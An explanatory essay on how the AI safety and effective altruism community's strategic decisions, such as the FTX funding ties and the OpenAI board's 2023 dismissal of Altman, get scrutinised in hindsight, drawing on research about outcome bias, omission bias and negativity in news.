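# Which decisions of the AI safety community are examined in hindsight, and which are not

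## The community, its decisions and how they come to be judged

The AI safety community is the loose collection of researchers, funders, advocates and organisations that work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Its oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2000. For a decade or more the field consisted of MIRI, a few philosophers at Oxford such as Nick Bostrom, and some online forums. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 do technical research and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. The true figure is probably higher, because the post counts staff at AI safety organisations and misses academics who do the same work without the label.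 A reader raised this objection and the post's author accepted it.

Since about 2010, members of the AI safety community have made many strategic choices about which companies to start, whom to fund, and what to publish or withhold. Journalists, critics and the members themselves have examined a few of these choices repeatedly and the rest hardly at all. This scrutiny can take the form of an inquiry, a trial, a book, a funder's review or a forum post. Which choices receive it, and how this affects the community's reputation, are questions more about how people judge past decisions than about AI.

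Much of the money and many of the people in AI safety come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. EA began with malaria nets and deworming. It now dominates AI safety funding, in part because it took the risk seriously when most academics thought it fringe, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication on AI whose own main funder comes from the EA world. A second source is the "rationalist" scene around the forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers still post their findings first. EA and AI safety overlap heavily but not completely, since plenty of EA's work has nothing to do with AI and some safety researchers keep their distance from the movement. The community's boundary is least clear at the AI companies, where safety researchers work alongside the people building the systems that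 worry them. The field growth post counts 40 safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

### Who decides when "the community" decides

No one can make decisions on behalf of this community. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, describes a movement with no chief executive, no membership rules and no organisation that regards itself as responsible for the whole. On his account, things happen because "someone tried to make it happen", and fail to happen because nobody tried. People inside the movement disagree even about who owns the name. MacAskill wrote that no trademark on "effective altruism" exists, while another forum post, *In what sense does EA have something like a leadership?*, says the Centre for Effective Altruism owns one.

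Yet power is very unevenly spread, and most of it comes from money. MacAskill estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied around 70 per cent of the money for EA movement-building. Open Philanthropy draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as The Next Web reported. Its share of AI safety funding looks similar. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that relies on best guesses from public information, estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025 and the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, about $60 million. The digest's total for all funders is about $554 million, which would make Coefficient Giving's share 72 per cent, though the digest counts a little of that money twice.

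Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, describes how much grantees depend on Coefficient Giving in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). He writes that one programme officer, deciding under uncertainty, can virtually settle whether an organisation survives, and that he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars discloses a commercial interest in donors spreading their money, but the figures make the dependence he describes hard to dispute.

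"The community decided" nearly always means that a few funders, founders or researchers decided, while others went along, objected or never heard about it. The phrase misleads even insiders. The forum post *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes "the plan" that the AI safety community followed in 2024, which was to buy time through voluntary commitments by AI companies, use moderately powerful AI to do safety research, and turn that research into technical and political solutions. A commenter replied that this was the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others in the field had been working to keep different plans alive. Onlookers are even less careful. MacAskill observed that they will often treat one person's act as the act of the whole movement, however it is organised, and so blame everyone for one person's disaster.

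### The main decisions, by date

Only some of the following are well known outside the field. Most of the founding years come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which dates OpenAI to 2016, although OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015.

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London to build general AI.
- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI as a non-profit rival to Google.
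- **2016:** The computer scientist Stuart Russell founds the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million and gains a seat on its board.
- **2017:** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish a way of training AI on people's ratings of its behaviour, the basis of what is now RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).
- **2019:** Open Philanthropy finances the start of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.
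- **2021:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- **2021:** Organisers at Stanford start MATS, which pairs beginners in safety research with mentors.
- **2022:** AI safety groups accept grants from the FTX Future Fund, months before the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapses.
- **2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter that asks for a six-month pause in training the largest models.
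- **2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **2023:** METR, which tests what AI models can do, splits off from the Alignment Research Center.
- **2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who is back within a week.
- **2024:** MIRI gives up most of its technical research and turns to advocacy.
- **2026:** Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announces Lightcone Commons, a shared grant round with money from several large donors.

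Almost every decision on the list was made by a handful of people. The two public letters had far more signatories, but small organisations drafted both. Any such list also leans towards the founding of organisations, because a founding has a date, whereas an organisation that nobody thought to found leaves nothing to record.

### A good decision and a good outcome

Judging any of these decisions requires separating the decision from its outcome. People make decisions based on what they can know at the time. Because a reckless decision can turn out well and a sound one badly, the outcome alone doesn't show which kind it was. People show outcome bias when they judge a decision by its result even though they already know everything the decider knew.

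Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran the experiments that made the idea standard. In the first, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases and rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead, and the man recovers in one version and dies in another. The students knew the risk in both versions. Across the matched cases, the same decision scored 0.70 points higher on average after a success than after a failure.

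That probably understates the effect, since each student saw both versions. Many remembered their earlier mark and repeated it, and 46 per cent of the pairs got identical ratings. Where the marks differed, the successful version got the higher one nearly five times as often as the failed version. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway.

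Their third experiment is more relevant to chances not taken. Forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to +30, and this time they also learned what the rejected option would have paid. Risky choices scored about 10 points higher when they won, and cautious choices scored about 5 points higher when the rejected gamble would have lost. So people do penalize passing up a good chance, perhaps half as heavily as taking a risk that fails, if they are told what the chance would have paid. Baron and Hershey remark that in medicine nobody usually knows this, and the same is true of a grant that no funder made.

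In the fifth experiment, students judged the better decision-maker more harshly. Each of 111 students considered letting a classmate choose between two card decks for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was ordinary and the other was a "mystery" deck of unknown mix. In some versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a losing card, which suggests that the mystery deck is poor, but it is a mistake after a winning card. When the classmate had won both rounds, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

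The first result came from only twenty students, but a larger study found a bigger effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered their analysis and gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, a gap of 1.1 points on the same seven-point scale. Cohen's *d*, the gap in standard deviations, was 0.77 when the patient had made the choice and 1.10 when the physician had. Most participants in this study thought that the outcome *should* count. The 44 who disagreed still rated the successful decision about 0.75 points higher.

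Aiyer and colleagues tested a single medical story and had no version without an outcome, so their figures can't show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it. Applying the result to AI safety is a larger problem. The experiments give the judge every probability the decider had, but outside a laboratory the judge rarely has them, and then, as Baron and Hershey point out, a bad outcome is reasonable evidence of a bad decision. A person who learns only that FTX collapsed may reasonably suspect that the groups who took its money had missed something, but it is a mistake to stop there without asking what those groups could have found out. A single outcome also reveals little about the odds, because estimating them takes many similar decisions, and no one founds an AI company or dismisses its chief executive that many times.

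### Whether it went well, and whether anyone noticed

Baron and Hershey mention in passing that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. Their experiments measured how a decision's outcome distorts the rating a judge gives it. They could not measure how the outcome affects whether anyone judges the decision at all, because the experimenters supplied a judge for every decision, whereas most decisions in life are never judged.

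Any decision falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it turned out well or badly and whether anyone noticed. "Well" and "badly" here are relative to what the deciders were trying to do.

| | Many people noticed | Few people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Turned out badly** | *Visible failure:* the ties to FTX | *Quiet failure:* governance plans of 2024 that came to nothing |
| **Turned out well** | *Visible success:* the 2023 statement on extinction | *Quiet success:* the MATS training programme |

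The FTX ties and the OpenAI board's removal of Altman each have a date, named people and an identifiable loss. The extinction statement achieved its aim of making the risk respectable to talk about. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and newspapers around the world covered it.

The entries in the right-hand column need more explanation because they are less well known. MATS began in 2021 as a small mentoring scheme. Transformer reports that applications have risen about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Applications measure demand rather than benefit, so listing MATS as a success is provisional, but someone outside the field is unlikely to have heard of the programme, let alone the decision to start it. For the quiet failure, *Have we already lost?* concedes that many of the governance and policy plans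 its author believed in two years earlier have failed. Those plans did not fail on any single day, and no court or board has held anyone to account for them. The concession appears in a blog post that its author describes as "written very quickly" for a writing residency.

People disagree about how to classify some decisions, and founding an AI company is the clearest case. The founding of Anthropic is widely discussed, but opinions on whether it turned out well vary from person to person and from year to year. The same post lists the community going "all-in" on Anthropic and losing its independence as a reason for gloom, and Anthropic's chance of taking and holding the lead as a reason for hope.

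Most people, friendly or hostile, base their opinion of the community's judgment on the left-hand column, and many on its top cell alone, because they haven't heard of the other decisions. The right-hand column contains successes that would raise their opinion and failures that would lower it, in unknown proportions, so they can't tell from the visible record whether their opinion is likely to be too high or too low.

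## What makes a decision likely to be looked back on

Decisions that people look back on tend to share seven features. Someone acted when they could have done nothing. A sudden event followed on a known date, and the result was bad. The people responsible can be identified, and so can the people who lost. Documents about the decision are public, and an opponent (a court, a rival or a journalist) had a motive to look for them. The ties to FTX have all seven features, and the dismissal of Altman has most of them. The governance plans of 2024 have a bad result but few of the other features.

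There is fair experimental evidence that people judge acts more harshly than omissions and pay more attention to bad news than to good news. The evidence for the other five factors is thinner, and much of the argument for them is reasoning about who is able to find out what.

### Acts and omissions

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to compare two investors. Mr Paul holds shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. Mr George holds shares in B and switches to A. Each then learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with B. Both now own shares in A and have missed the same gain, yet 92 per cent of respondents thought George would feel more regret, according to *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994). The usual explanation is that George can easily imagine having left his shares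 alone, while Paul has to imagine doing something he never did.

Regret is the decider's own feeling, but retrospective scrutiny usually comes from other people. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested how outsiders judge by giving 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player due to meet the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing. In another Lendl orders it unprompted, and John could warn him but says nothing. Both times Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. Thirty-seven students (65 per cent) rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and 68 per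 cent thought saying nothing was less bad than lying.

The students also acted as a jury in an imaginary lawsuit by Lendl. Thirty-four wanted John to pay more if he had recommended the dressing, 14 wanted equal damages, and nobody wanted him to pay more for keeping quiet. Most of those who drew the distinction said John's silence did less to cause the stomach ache, since Lendl had chosen the dressing himself. Spranca and colleagues think this is a mistake, because they judge responsibility by whether a different choice by John would have changed the result, which it would have.

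One could defend the students by saying that people who act usually have stronger intentions than people who don't. In a follow-up, John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it first, and John stays silent. Of the 33 people who agreed that John's intention was the same either way, ten still thought recommending the dressing was worse, and none thought staying silent was worse. That is a smaller share than before, though the experimenters had changed several things at once. One participant who saw no moral difference wrote that after the silence "only John will ever know the immorality of his deeds". The ratings could not capture whether other people would know what John had done, which may matter more than the ratings for a community's record.

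Some people dislike acting even when the act reduces harm. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people about an infection that causes brain damage in 20 per cent of patients, and a treatment that prevents it but itself causes brain damage in 15 per cent. In 13 per cent of their comparisons, people preferred no treatment even though it carried the higher risk. When treatment carried the higher risk, they preferred it in only 2 per cent. Starting an AI company in the hope of making a dangerous race less dangerous is a similar gamble, except that nobody knows the probability of harm from either choice.

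These were small samples from one university. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the work in a preregistered study of 313 people, *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, and found the same pattern. The best overall estimate comes from Yeung, Yay and Feldman's meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021). The average gap between harmful acts and harmful omissions was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests pointed to publication bias (studies that find an effect are easier to publish), but the gap remained after most of the corrections.

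An effect of that size could tilt a reviewer's verdict, but it is too small to explain why one decision gets a trial and several books while another is ignored. What people notice probably matters more than how they apportion blame, and people are poor at noticing absences, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In 1980, Newman, Wolff and Hearst found that adult participants learned a rule much more easily when it depended on the presence of a symbol than when it depended on its absence.

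Gilovich and Medvec collect related results. When players of a simple card game had to reverse the outcome on paper, they usually strengthened the losing hand rather than weakening the winning one. People who heard the result of a hockey game or a tug-of-war credited the winner's strength more than they blamed the loser's weakness. Students expected extra study to raise their marks by more than the same amount of missed study would lower them. In each case, people gave more weight to what was present than to what was missing. Anyone who judges a funder by its public list of grants is in the same position, because the list shows every grant and no refusals.

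Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always thought worse of an act than of an omission when both led to the poorer result, but that the gap shrank or reversed when both led to the better one. A successful act may therefore earn more praise than an equally wise decision not to act.

Decision-makers can anticipate which of their choices will be examined later. *The omission strategy* proposes that people choose omissions because others condemn them less than actions. A programme officer who expects critics to examine failed grants and ignore refusals has a reason to refuse an application, whatever its merits.

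### Bad results and sudden ones

Outcome bias lowers a decision's rating only after someone has taken enough interest to rate it, and bad news attracts interest more easily. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments by Upworthy, a news website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Of 22,743 experiments run between 2013 and 2015, 12,448 remained after filtering. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so a negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views.

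The effect of negative words on clicks is small for one headline but considerable for a website that depends on clicks. It was strongest in stories about government and the economy. Sad words raised the click rate, while fearful words lowered it, which the researchers had not predicted. If that holds for AI, it favours stories about past harm over warnings of future harm.

Each Upworthy experiment compared wordings of a single story, so the results show that gloomier wording attracts readers, but not that gloomier events do. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing the second because it compared different articles. It counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to each of 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*. After adjustment for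 other characteristics of the articles, negative articles got 91 per cent more shares (98 per cent more on Facebook and 34 per cent more on Twitter).

The study was observational, so other features of the negative articles may explain part of the difference. Earlier research is also more mixed. Watson and colleagues mention a study of Dutch news in which positive articles spread further, and another in which positive articles were more likely to make the *New York Times* most-emailed list.

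A bad result also needs to have happened at a particular time for people to look back on the decision behind it. Reporters need a current event to cover, an inquiry needs a period to examine, and anniversaries bring writers back to the subject. The nearest laboratory evidence concerns unusual behaviour rather than sudden results. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated three older experiments and confirmed that people expect more regret when a bad outcome follows exceptional behaviour than when it follows routine behaviour.

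Many omissions can't be traced to a particular moment. Gilovich and Medvec observe that people often regret something that built up over time, such as years of spending too little time with their children, and can't point to the day when they went wrong. Similarly, if AI safety funders neglected some country's government for a decade, the failure would be as real as a bad grant, but a critic would have trouble identifying a particular decision to examine.

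### Names, losers, papers and opponents

The students who excused John did so because they could see another cause of the stomach ache, Lendl's own order. People discount one person's part when they can see other causes, and in a loose community they always can. When a whole field drifts into a policy, each member can point to the rest, whereas a reporter covering a board's dismissal of a chief executive has only a handful of people to call. Names also attract readers. Robertson and colleagues found that stories their software grouped under "People" drew more clicks than most, and stories under "Government & Economy" fewer, although the grouping was rough.

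People who know that a decision harmed them have a reason to do something about it. For the question about damages, Spranca and colleagues had to ask the students to suppose that Lendl had learned from witnesses what John knew. Without the witnesses, Lendl would have had a stomach ache but no reason to sue. Somebody who loses a deposit at a failed exchange knows how much they lost and whom to sue, but somebody whom an undeveloped safety technique would have protected doesn't know that they have lost anything.

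People who lose from a decision and have a claim become its opponents, and opponents bring documents to light. A plaintiff can make the other side hand over its emails, a prosecutor can seize them, and a journalist can persuade someone to leak them. Once the documents are public, later writers don't have to search for them. So a decision that begins with two or three of the seven features tends to gain the others, and one that begins with none has nothing to set this process off. This is inferred rather than measured, because an experiment can't assign lawsuits at random.

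Watson and colleagues compared political articles mainly about politicians on the news site's own side with those mainly about the other side. They found some evidence that negativity raises sharing more when the article is about the other side. This was true in seven of their eight combinations of newspaper and platform, and the difference was statistically significant in five of those seven. The AI safety community also has opponents, including investors who want less regulation and critics who think that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Both groups can use stories in which the community behaved badly, but they gain little from an account of a careful decision that worked.

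People do examine omissions after a visible disaster. They ask who ignored the warnings, and the inquiry covers those who did nothing as well as those who acted. When the only result of an omission is that something good never happened, no event prompts people to look back at it.

### Two funders

Suppose two foundations, Alder and Birch, each receive a request for $2 million from a different team that wants to start a laboratory to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Alder funds its team, which hires twelve people, quarrels, misses its deadlines and closes the laboratory after eighteen months. Birch turns down its team, which with the money would have built a test that most AI companies came to use. Both foundations made a mistake, and Birch's cost the world far more than $2 million.

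| Who might learn of it | Alder's grant | Birch's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's staff | Know the reasons and the result | Know the reasons and never the result |
| The applicants | Know nearly everything | Know that Birch refused and can only guess what would have followed |
| The laboratory's employees | Twelve people lose their jobs | Would-be employees work elsewhere and never hear of it |
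| Other funders | See the announcement and later the closure | See nothing unless the applicants tell them |
| Journalists and critics | Have a date, a sum and twelve people to call | Have no event to report |
| Later historians | Find the grant in a public list | Find a letter, if the foundation kept it and opens its files |

Strictly speaking, Birch also acted, since its staff held a meeting and wrote a letter. Gilovich and Medvec had the same difficulty when they sorted people's regrets into actions and inactions, because every action implies an inaction and every inaction implies an action. They classified each regret by what the person emphasised, and their two judges agreed on 204 of 213. People seem to classify such cases without much trouble, and most will see a refusal that leaves the world as it was as a non-event.

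The most important fact in the table is that Birch's own staff never learn the result. In the puzzle about the two investors, Paul learns exactly how much he would have made with company B, because the experimenters wrote that into the story. Spranca and colleagues note that earlier experiments on regret all supplied this information, and suspect that the gap between acts and omissions may be wider in ordinary life, where nobody supplies it.

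The people at Birch may still be uneasy. *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) reports work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede suggesting that people feel more regret when they don't know what the rejected option would have brought than when they do. That uncertainty can trouble a programme officer for years without giving anyone anything to publish.

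People would learn of Birch's mistake if the rejected team raised the money elsewhere and succeeded. But the test would then exist, so the refusal would have done little harm beyond delaying it. Most refusals that become famous are of this kind.

### Whether time evens things out

Evidence suggests that people's tendency to regret what they did more than what they failed to do fades with time. Gilovich and Medvec telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and asked which they regretted more when they looked back on their lives, things they had done or things they had not done. Three quarters chose things they had not done. They then collected the biggest regrets of 77 people, from Cornell students to nursing home residents. Of the 203 regrets about the person's own conduct, 63 per cent were failures to act. Missed education and not seizing the moment came up most often.

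Two further studies gave students versions of a scenario in which Dave and Jim are both unsure whether to change universities. Dave stays, Jim transfers, and both are unhappy with the result. In the first version, 76 per cent of students expected Jim to feel more regret at the start, and 64 per cent expected Dave to feel more in the long run. In another study, 32 people at bus stops and in laundry rooms compared their worst action with their worst inaction. For the past week, 53 per cent regretted the action more, but for their whole lives, 84 per cent regretted the inaction more.

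Gilovich and Medvec offer several reasons. People repair their bad acts, for instance by leaving the wrong job, and they find consolations in what they can't repair. The obstacles that once kept them from acting also come to look smaller. For example, Cornell alumni about three and a half years after graduation thought an extra course would have harmed their studies and social lives less than current students expected it to harm theirs. Finally, the harm from an act is limited to what actually happened, whereas the benefits of a missed chance are "bounded only by the imagination".

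If communities behaved like this, the AI safety community of 2035 would talk less about FTX and more about what it failed to attempt in the 2010s and 2020s. There are good reasons to doubt that it will, one of which is that the finding has only partly held up. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated the research with 988 people. According to *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, the survey question and the two scenario studies replicated with weaker effects, but the comparison of people's own recent and lifelong regrets did not replicate. That comparison was the only one of the five studies that tested for the change over time in real regrets.

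Money may also be an exception. Gilovich and Medvec's list included six regrets about an unwise financial action and only two about failing to make a financial transaction. Eight cases are weak evidence, but refusing a grant seems more like not buying a share than like neglecting a friendship.

Kahneman instead objected that old regrets about inaction were mostly wistful and didn't trouble people much. He, Gilovich and Medvec settled part of the dispute through joint research. *Varieties of regret* reports that regrets about actions mainly bring out "hot" emotions such as anger. This matters for scrutiny because angry people are more likely than wistful people to file complaints and give interviews.

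Nobody can regret a chance they never knew they had, so the passage of time makes no difference in Birch's case. When people do look back on missed chances, time makes them more willing to look but also worse judges, because they have forgotten what made the option seem hard. Somebody who concludes in 2035 that the community should have run a mass political campaign in 2016 will be comparing its real campaigns, with their disappointments, to an imaginary one that went well.

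### From the laboratory to a community

Members of a community have values and working relationships that the participants in these experiments lacked, and their values may well shrink the bias. *Norm theory and the action-effect* (Feldman and Albarracín, 2016) reports four experiments in which social norms changed whether people expected more regret from acting or from holding back. Zeelenberg (2002) discusses cases in which people regret inaction more. Effective altruism has an unusually strong norm in favour of acting. Spranca and colleagues name the philosopher Peter Singer, one of the movement's main inspirations, among those who consider the difference between acts and omissions morally irrelevant. A member who agrees with Singer should blame Birch at least as much as Alder.

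A funder's role may have the same effect. Yeung, Yay and Feldman found signs that the size of the gap depends on whether the person had a responsibility to act, but they had too few studies to be sure. Choosing between applications is a foundation's job, so it cannot easily claim, as some students did for the silent witness, that it had a right to mind its own business.

But neither doctrine nor duty makes a refusal visible. Even an impartial reviewer will write about Alder rather than Birch if they have a list of Alder's grants but no record of what Birch turned down.

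Outside the laboratory, the judges also have something to lose, unlike the students who rated John's morality and would never need a favour from him. The person best placed to complain about a bad refusal is the applicant, who will probably have to apply for funding again, and in AI safety probably to Coefficient Giving. Lewars describes strategy meetings in which people ask what that funder would think, which suggests how an open complaint would feel to the person making it. The community's habit of public self-criticism counters this pressure to stay silent to some extent. For example, *Have we already lost?* reviews failed plans, although no court or board had asked for a review. Still, criticising one's own side's plans in general is less risky than criticising a named funder's decision.

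The findings about readers apply least well to the biggest cases. Clicks may influence which stories an editor commissions, but prosecutors don't choose cases by headline, and the collapse of FTX would have led to a trial even if nobody had shared an article about it. The community's history also can't show which of the seven features led people to look back on a decision, because the features weren't varied one at a time as they would be in an experiment, and the FTX case had all seven.

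## Two heavily examined failures: the FTX ties and the OpenAI board

FTX was the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange until it collapsed in November 2022. Its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been spending customers' deposits on property, political donations and investments. AP (2026) reported that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried was also a prominent donor to effective altruism, and in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which he financed, made grants to people working on AI safety.

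The fund had close ties to Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American, that served as the legal entities for about a dozen projects. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. EV trustee Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, which had created the fund, and another trustee, William MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to the fund.

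### Who examined the FTX ties, and with what powers

The prosecutors had the strongest powers, but they were pursuing Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, not the people who took his donations. A New York jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in June 2026, days after he applied for a presidential pardon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). The trial did help the community on one point, because three former colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud.

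In *EV updates* (2023), Zach Robinson, who ran EV's American charity, announced that EV's two charities had paid the bankrupt exchange's administrators $26,786,503, which equalled everything EV had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A reader pointed out that this was about 90 per cent of what FTX had ever given EV. The rest dated from 2018 and 2019, and another reader thought it too small to be worth suing over. That reader also expected the administrators to press most other recipients less hard, because the sums were much smaller and senior bankruptcy lawyers charged $2,000 an hour. The administrators did pursue at least one AI safety group, the Center for AI Safety. In October 2023 their lawyers asked the court for permission to demand records from it about $6.5 million that FTX had paid it.

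Repaying the money doesn't settle whether EV should have taken it. Soon after the collapse, EV had hired the law firm Mintz, where a team led by Jason Halperin, a former federal prosecutor, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. They found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. EV published that conclusion but kept the details private, saying that witnesses had not agreed to publication and that it could waive legal privilege. Mintz could not compel anyone to talk, and it was investigating its own client.

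EV's British trustees reported themselves to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later and several times compelled people to hand over documents. Its report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), concluded that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money. It found no evidence that any conflict of interest had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It also identified weaknesses that predated the collapse. The two trustees with FTX connections had left it unclear at times whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. EV had begun to require new trustees to declare possible conflicts of interest only in October 2022, a month before FTX fell. Staff had not followed the charity's financial policies as its income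 grew.

None of these bodies published anything on what effective altruists had been told about Bankman-Fried's character, but reporters looked into it. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024), a long forum post, collects their findings. In 2018 several co-founders and staff left Alameda Research, his trading firm, after a dispute with him. Time reported, citing four people, that some of those who left had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and others about his honesty. MacAskill says the complaints he heard were about bad management and excessive risk-taking, and that he learned of the dispute only afterwards. Semafor reported that CEA's trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. The New Yorker reported that in July 2022 someone warned a private online group of EA leaders that a government body was investigating Bankman-Fried. MacAskill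 told the magazine that he didn't recall seeing the message.

Journalists can't compel testimony either, and much of their reporting comes from unnamed sources with their own grievances. The post treats the reports as questions for an inquiry to answer, and calls it very unlikely that any EA leader knew of the fraud or should have anticipated it. Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* (2023) reports that Bankman-Fried gave most of his early earnings as a trader to three charities, including 80,000 Hours and CEA.

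Surveys measured how the community felt about the FTX crisis, but not whether anyone had made bad decisions. In December 2022, 1,312 people answered the survey reported in Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leadership. Fifty-eight per cent had new concerns about the movement's central organisations because of the crisis, but only 25 per cent had new concerns about its principles. CEA, one of those organisations, collaborated on the survey, and people who had already left the movement in disgust were unlikely to respond.

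In *Updates on community health survey results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) report surveying 398 people a year later. Average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 out of 10 to 6.77. Respondents remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse (6.9) than they had said they were at the time (7.4). Moss and colleagues suggest that people may have been recalling a slightly later moment, when more details had come out. What people learned later may also have changed how they remembered the earlier period. Either way, someone looking back in 2024 on a decision from 2022 will struggle to recall how things seemed then.

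### The inquiry that nobody held

In early 2024 Rob Bensinger, who has worked on research communications at MIRI, asked whether anyone was being paid to find out how effective altruists had handled Bankman-Fried and what they should do differently. In updates to *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024), he recorded that CEA staff, Oliver Habryka and Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from EV's American board in 2023, had all confirmed that nobody was. Kagan wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried and then shown no interest in investigating, and she called for an external inquiry with public results.

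In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), Robinson defended the decision not to hold an investigation. He argued that courts, authors and reporters had already published so much that an investigator would need private information to learn anything new. The people who held it had legal and reputational reasons to stay silent, and would probably talk only if the published findings were vague and anonymous, which would not restore trust. He also argued that sceptics wouldn't believe an investigator from inside the movement, while an outsider would struggle to understand it. Finally, he cited the cost, as legal fees for Mintz and related work had already exceeded $750,000.

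Some of this is persuasive. A private inquiry can't promise witnesses immunity, and a person who ignored a warning has little to gain from admitting it. But Robinson also says that people who wanted an inquiry often didn't know how much was already public, because the information was scattered. That is a good reason to pay somebody to assemble it, which would need no secret sources. One reader of Bensinger's post guessed that a full inquiry would take 100 interviews and a year of one person's time, which would probably have cost less than hiring Mintz. The same reader thought it hadn't happened because it was a lot of work, nobody saw it as their job, and it would mean criticising powerful people.

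Another explanation came from someone involved in the early response, who told Bensinger that the leaders were short of time, faced logistical difficulties and were little concerned with protecting reputations. Robinson adds that some mistakes were omissions and that many people shared responsibility for others, so it was often unclear who should account for them. EV's lawyers were also advising staff to say little in public. The episode led to a criminal trial, a regulator's inquiry and several books, but not to a general account of what the community itself should have done.

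### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him: the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Toner and McCauley had links with effective altruism, whose influence on the board went back to Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

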